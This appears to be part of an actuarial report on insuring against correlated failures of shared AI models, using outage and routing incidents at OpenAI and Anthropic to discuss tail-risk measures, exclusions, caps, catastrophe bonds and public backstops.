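| Claude Sonnet 4 routing, August 2025 | 0.8% of requests, 16% in the worst hour | 30 days to the first fix | In a group |
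| OpenAI deployment, February 2026 | About 35% fewer successful requests at the peak | 20 minutes | In a group |

The first of these failures came from new weights, and the other three came from the software and machines around the AI model. Changes to the surrounding software also led to a run of complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to a lower default setting for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write shorter answers. These problems did not affect customers who used the same AI models through the API.

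Both companies first try changes on a small group of users, but both let these faults through. Users in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Anthropic's tests missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. In the earlier example of staggered releases, a trial on 5% of copies cut the addition to the 99% ES from 10 points to half a point. If trials expose only half of faulty releases, the addition is still 5.25 points.

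### From failed requests to failed copies

An insurer needs to know how many customers a failure affected and how badly, but an error rate measures only the share of requests that failed. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

Suppose a firm sends 100 requests a day and each has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server. If the requests are independent, the 99% ES is 4.0 misrouted requests a day. If every request goes to the same server as the first, the ES is 80, even though each request still has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted. Anthropic's routing was between these two cases.

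The effect of the June 2025 outage on ES similarly depends on how long an occasion is. If an occasion is an hour, six hours a year at a 35% error rate add about 2.4 percentage points to the 99% ES. If an occasion is a day, and a copy counts as failed when any of its requests fails that day, the increase depends on whether the same copies were failing throughout. Assuming that all copies send equal traffic, at least 35% of them failed at some point and possibly all did, so one such day a year would add between 10 and 27 points.

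### Why the reports do not yield a mixing distribution

To estimate the distribution of Q, an analyst needs the failing share on every occasion, including ordinary ones, but providers write up only the failures they notice and choose to explain. Users began complaining about Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation and opened an investigation only in late August. A weaker fault might never have led to a report.

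Public databases of AI incidents have the same gap. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study that compared insurance products with 3,054 publicly documented incidents from 2024 to 2026. It found no incidents of model drift, a gradual decline in performance as inputs change, although several products cover it. Gradual declines rarely make news, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that drift is harmless.

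Many reports also omit the share of users affected. On 23 July 2026, a network fault at an infrastructure provider disrupted OpenAI's services for nearly seven hours, but OpenAI (2026) mentions only "some users". Two days later, an incompatible configuration update broke logins and other functions twice in one night, the second time because an automated system had reinstalled it. OpenAI (2026) again does not give that share.

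A failure can be measured well and still cause no loss. OpenAI (2026) describes an incident on 2 June 2026 in which a single configuration change delayed API answers, locked some users out of ChatGPT and made the programming tool Codex wrongly reject requests as too frequent. A delay may cost one firm nothing but make another miss a deadline, and none of these reports gives the cost in either case.

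Providers' uptime figures have a denominator, but they are averages and don't show the tail. OpenAI's status page has shown 99.95% uptime for ChatGPT conversations, with a note that its figures combine all subscription tiers, AI models and types of error. If 0.05% of requests fail on average, the 99% ES can be anywhere from 0.05% to 5% of requests.

The page contains a hint of joint failure between products. Codex's four components each had 99.94% uptime, as did the group as a whole. ChatGPT's 16 components had downtimes that summed to about 0.80%, and the group's downtime was 0.74%. If a group counts as down whenever any component is, Codex's components failed almost entirely together and ChatGPT's failed mostly at different times. An insurer would need the same comparison between customers.

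Base rates also matter when outages at different providers coincide. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre that also affected "compute partners". Nobody has publicly confirmed a common cause.

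If each provider has an outage on 5% of days, independently of the others, all three will have one on the same day about once in 22 years. At 20% of days, this will happen about three times a year. The news reports do not show which rate is closer to the truth, so the coincidence alone does not show how strongly the providers depend on one another.

### Pricing without claims

Insurers have little claims data for estimating the tail. Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any product that explicitly covers AI. Two specialist firms, Armilla and AIUC, had sold such cover for less than two policy years. Munich Re has sold its performance guarantee since 2018 but does not publish losses for it.

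The industry has published mostly expert judgement. Bolivar, in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, summarises a white paper by Gallagher Re, a broker of reinsurance (insurance for insurers). Gallagher Re warns that a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once, without the limits in space and time that a natural catastrophe has. It also warns that contracts often limit the vendor's liability, which leaves the loss with the firm using the AI. Bolivar reports no probability or size for such an event. Gallagher Re knows how reinsurers think about accumulated losses, but it has a commercial interest in new kinds of cover.

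Leung and colleagues compare the failure of a shared AI model with six classical conditions for insurability. They judge that the event is random, that customers cannot provoke it, and that its probability can be partly assessed from providers' incident histories, though these are sparse. In their view, the other three conditions fail because losses are not independent, the largest possible loss has no limit, and no customer would pay a premium high enough to cover it.

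The last of these judgements depends on the joint distribution of the copies' failures. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 firms a policy that pays $1 million if their copy fails during the year, and each copy's probability of failing, p, is 0.1%. Expected claims are $1,000 per policy, however the failures depend on one another. The insurer also holds capital equal to the 99% ES, and its investors expect a 10% annual return on that capital.

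If failures are independent, ES is about 19 claims, and the cost of capital adds $193 to the premium. Under the all-or-nothing law, ES is 1,000 claims, and the cost of capital adds $10,000. At the 99.9% level, the cost of capital adds $100,000, which few firms would pay for $1 million of cover. But a 99.5% VaR, the measure behind European insurers' capital requirements, would be zero under the same law, so the cover would look cheap.

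Actuaries often estimate total losses by simulating how often claims occur and how large each one is. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, applies this method to a related problem, the cost to an AI provider of subscribers who use more than they pay for. With 10,000 subscribers and an expected cost of $300,000, the 99% ES is only $310,000. Dividing the subscribers into light and heavy users raises the ES by only 2% to 4%, because usage caps limit what the heaviest users can cost.

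The tail is so thin because Gomes uses independence between subscribers as a working assumption. If a software fault doubled everyone's usage in 1% of periods, ES would be close to $600,000, as long as few subscribers reached their caps. The simulation would work equally well with or without a shared fault, but someone has to supply the fault's probability.

### Borrowing from cloud outages and CrowdStrike

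One way to estimate that probability is to use data from a similar process with a longer record. Gomes cites a small literature on pricing insurance against cloud outages, in which downtime is the random variable. Leung and colleagues consider software supply chain failures, such as the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, the closest analogue to a failure of a shared AI model.

Cloud outage records suit part of the problem well, because most of the failures above began with a network, an operating system or a configuration file, and cloud companies have had such failures for years. Figures borrowed from these records still need care. In the outage of 23 July 2026, a fault disrupted traffic in one region, and the infrastructure provider's automatic defences against attack then cut off traffic in others. An analyst who had assumed that regions fail independently would have missed the disruption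 in those other regions.

The July 2024 failure of CrowdStrike's security software is a better comparison for a failure of the AI model itself. CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its customers' Windows computers, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Much of this also applies to a shared AI model. A single vendor decided when the file arrived, and identical software reacted to it in the same way at otherwise unrelated airlines, hospitals and banks. Computers with other operating systems were unaffected, as firms that use a different AI model might be. An AI provider can also replace the weights behind a service without involving each customer, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

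An analyst who took the failing share, Q, from CrowdStrike would probably set it too high for AI models. Computers that loaded the CrowdStrike file crashed, so Q was close to 1 among the exposed machines. A faulty AI model usually still answers, and it goes wrong only on some inputs.

The same analyst might set the duration too low. A crashed computer is obvious, but OpenAI needed a weekend to recognise the fault in GPT-4o and Anthropic needed weeks to recognise its own. A fault that is hard to notice can lose as much work as an obvious one. When 35% of requests fail for six hours, the fleet loses the equivalent of 2.1 hours of work. An update that spoiled only 3% of answers for three days would lose slightly more, 2.2 hours, and firms might already have acted on the spoiled answers.

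A provider can restore an earlier version of an AI model centrally, which took about a day for GPT-4o, but this does not undo the payments or advice the model sent out in the meantime.

The frequency of failures is the hardest thing to estimate from other cases, because it depends on the number of occasions for failure. If a vendor had one such failure in ten years, the 95% confidence interval for its annual probability would run from about 0.25% to 45%. If all of an insurer's customers would claim together, its 99% ES for a year could then be anywhere from 25% to 100% of its total exposure.

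### What exclusions, limits and backstops assume

An insurer that can't estimate the tail can still try to keep it out of its policies. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to exclude losses arising out of generative AI by adding standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a broader exclusion, which by Leung and colleagues' count applies to 39 of their 55 threats.

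An insurer can exclude AI losses without estimating their probability, but the exclusion works only if its wording covers the cause of the loss. In the June 2025 outage, an operating-system update stopped an AI service, and lawyers could argue over whether a resulting loss arose out of generative AI. Leung and colleagues find that standard cyber policies do not clearly include or exclude the failure of a shared AI model. Insurers had a similar problem with cyberattacks after the NotPetya malware of 2017, and by 2020 Lloyd's of London required property policies to state whether they covered such attacks. Until policies are equally clear about AI, insurers may be exposed to tail losses that they have neither measured nor priced.

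Limits cap what each policy pays, and therefore the total, but policies can still pay out together. AIUC advertises cover of up to $50 million, so 20 full-sized policies could produce $1 billion in claims from one event. Munich Re limits each guarantee and asks for regular reports, which let it spot a cluster of failures early. Those reports would help with a fault that lasts for weeks, like Anthropic's, but not with one that ends in 20 minutes.

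An insurer can also cap its total payment for any one provider's failure. In the example with 10,000 policies, a cap of $100 million would cut the 99% ES under the all-or-nothing law from $1 billion to $10 million. But each firm would receive $10,000 instead of $1 million, so customers would bear most of the tail loss themselves. Leung and colleagues expect such caps to appear before any public scheme.

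Firms could also spread the loss by arranging a second AI provider, but this reduces their dependence on the first only if the second has real spare capacity and does not fail at the same time. Firms in one industry could form a mutual pool that keeps small losses and buys cover for large ones. If all the members use the same AI model, they can all suffer losses at once, which is the same problem a single insurer has.

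Catastrophe bonds would pass the tail on to investors, who lose their money if a specified event occurs. Leung and colleagues say that no such bonds exist for AI because nobody has agreed on an event that tracks insured losses. For example, if a bond paid out whenever more than half of a provider's API requests failed for at least an hour, none of the four failures in the table would have triggered it. Neither would the routing error of 24 June 2025 in OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* (2025), when most requests to one part of the API failed, but for only 13 minutes. The GPT-4o update would not have triggered it at any threshold, because requests went through normally.

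The last option is a public backstop, modelled on the US programme for terrorism insurance, in which the government pays once insured losses pass a threshold. Leung and colleagues expect it to be adopted last, because no AI failure has yet been large enough to force governments to act. It would also work poorly if policies excluded most AI losses, because a disaster could then ruin many firms while insured losses stayed below the threshold.

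A government backstop reduces insurers' exposure to the form of the joint failure law by moving that exposure to the public. In the earlier example of a large fleet with p = 1% and ρ = 0.10, private insurers could pay for failures of up to 5% of the fleet on any occasion, and the government could pay for the rest.

| Joint failure law, p = 1%, ρ = 0.10 | Private 99% ES | Average public cost, 5% threshold | Average public cost, 15% threshold |
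|---|---|---|---|
| Two-rate law (32.3% or 0.68% fail) | 5% | 0.27% | 0.17% |
| Common-shock law | 1.3% | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| Frequent mild days (10.9% or none fail) | 5% | 0.54% | 0 |

All figures are shares of the fleet, and the private ES is for the 5% threshold. At that threshold, the average public cost is more than five times as high under frequent mild days as under the common-shock law. At a 15% threshold, the mild days cost the government nothing. A legislature choosing between the two thresholds would therefore be making an assumption about the shape of the tail, even with reliable estimates of p and ρ.
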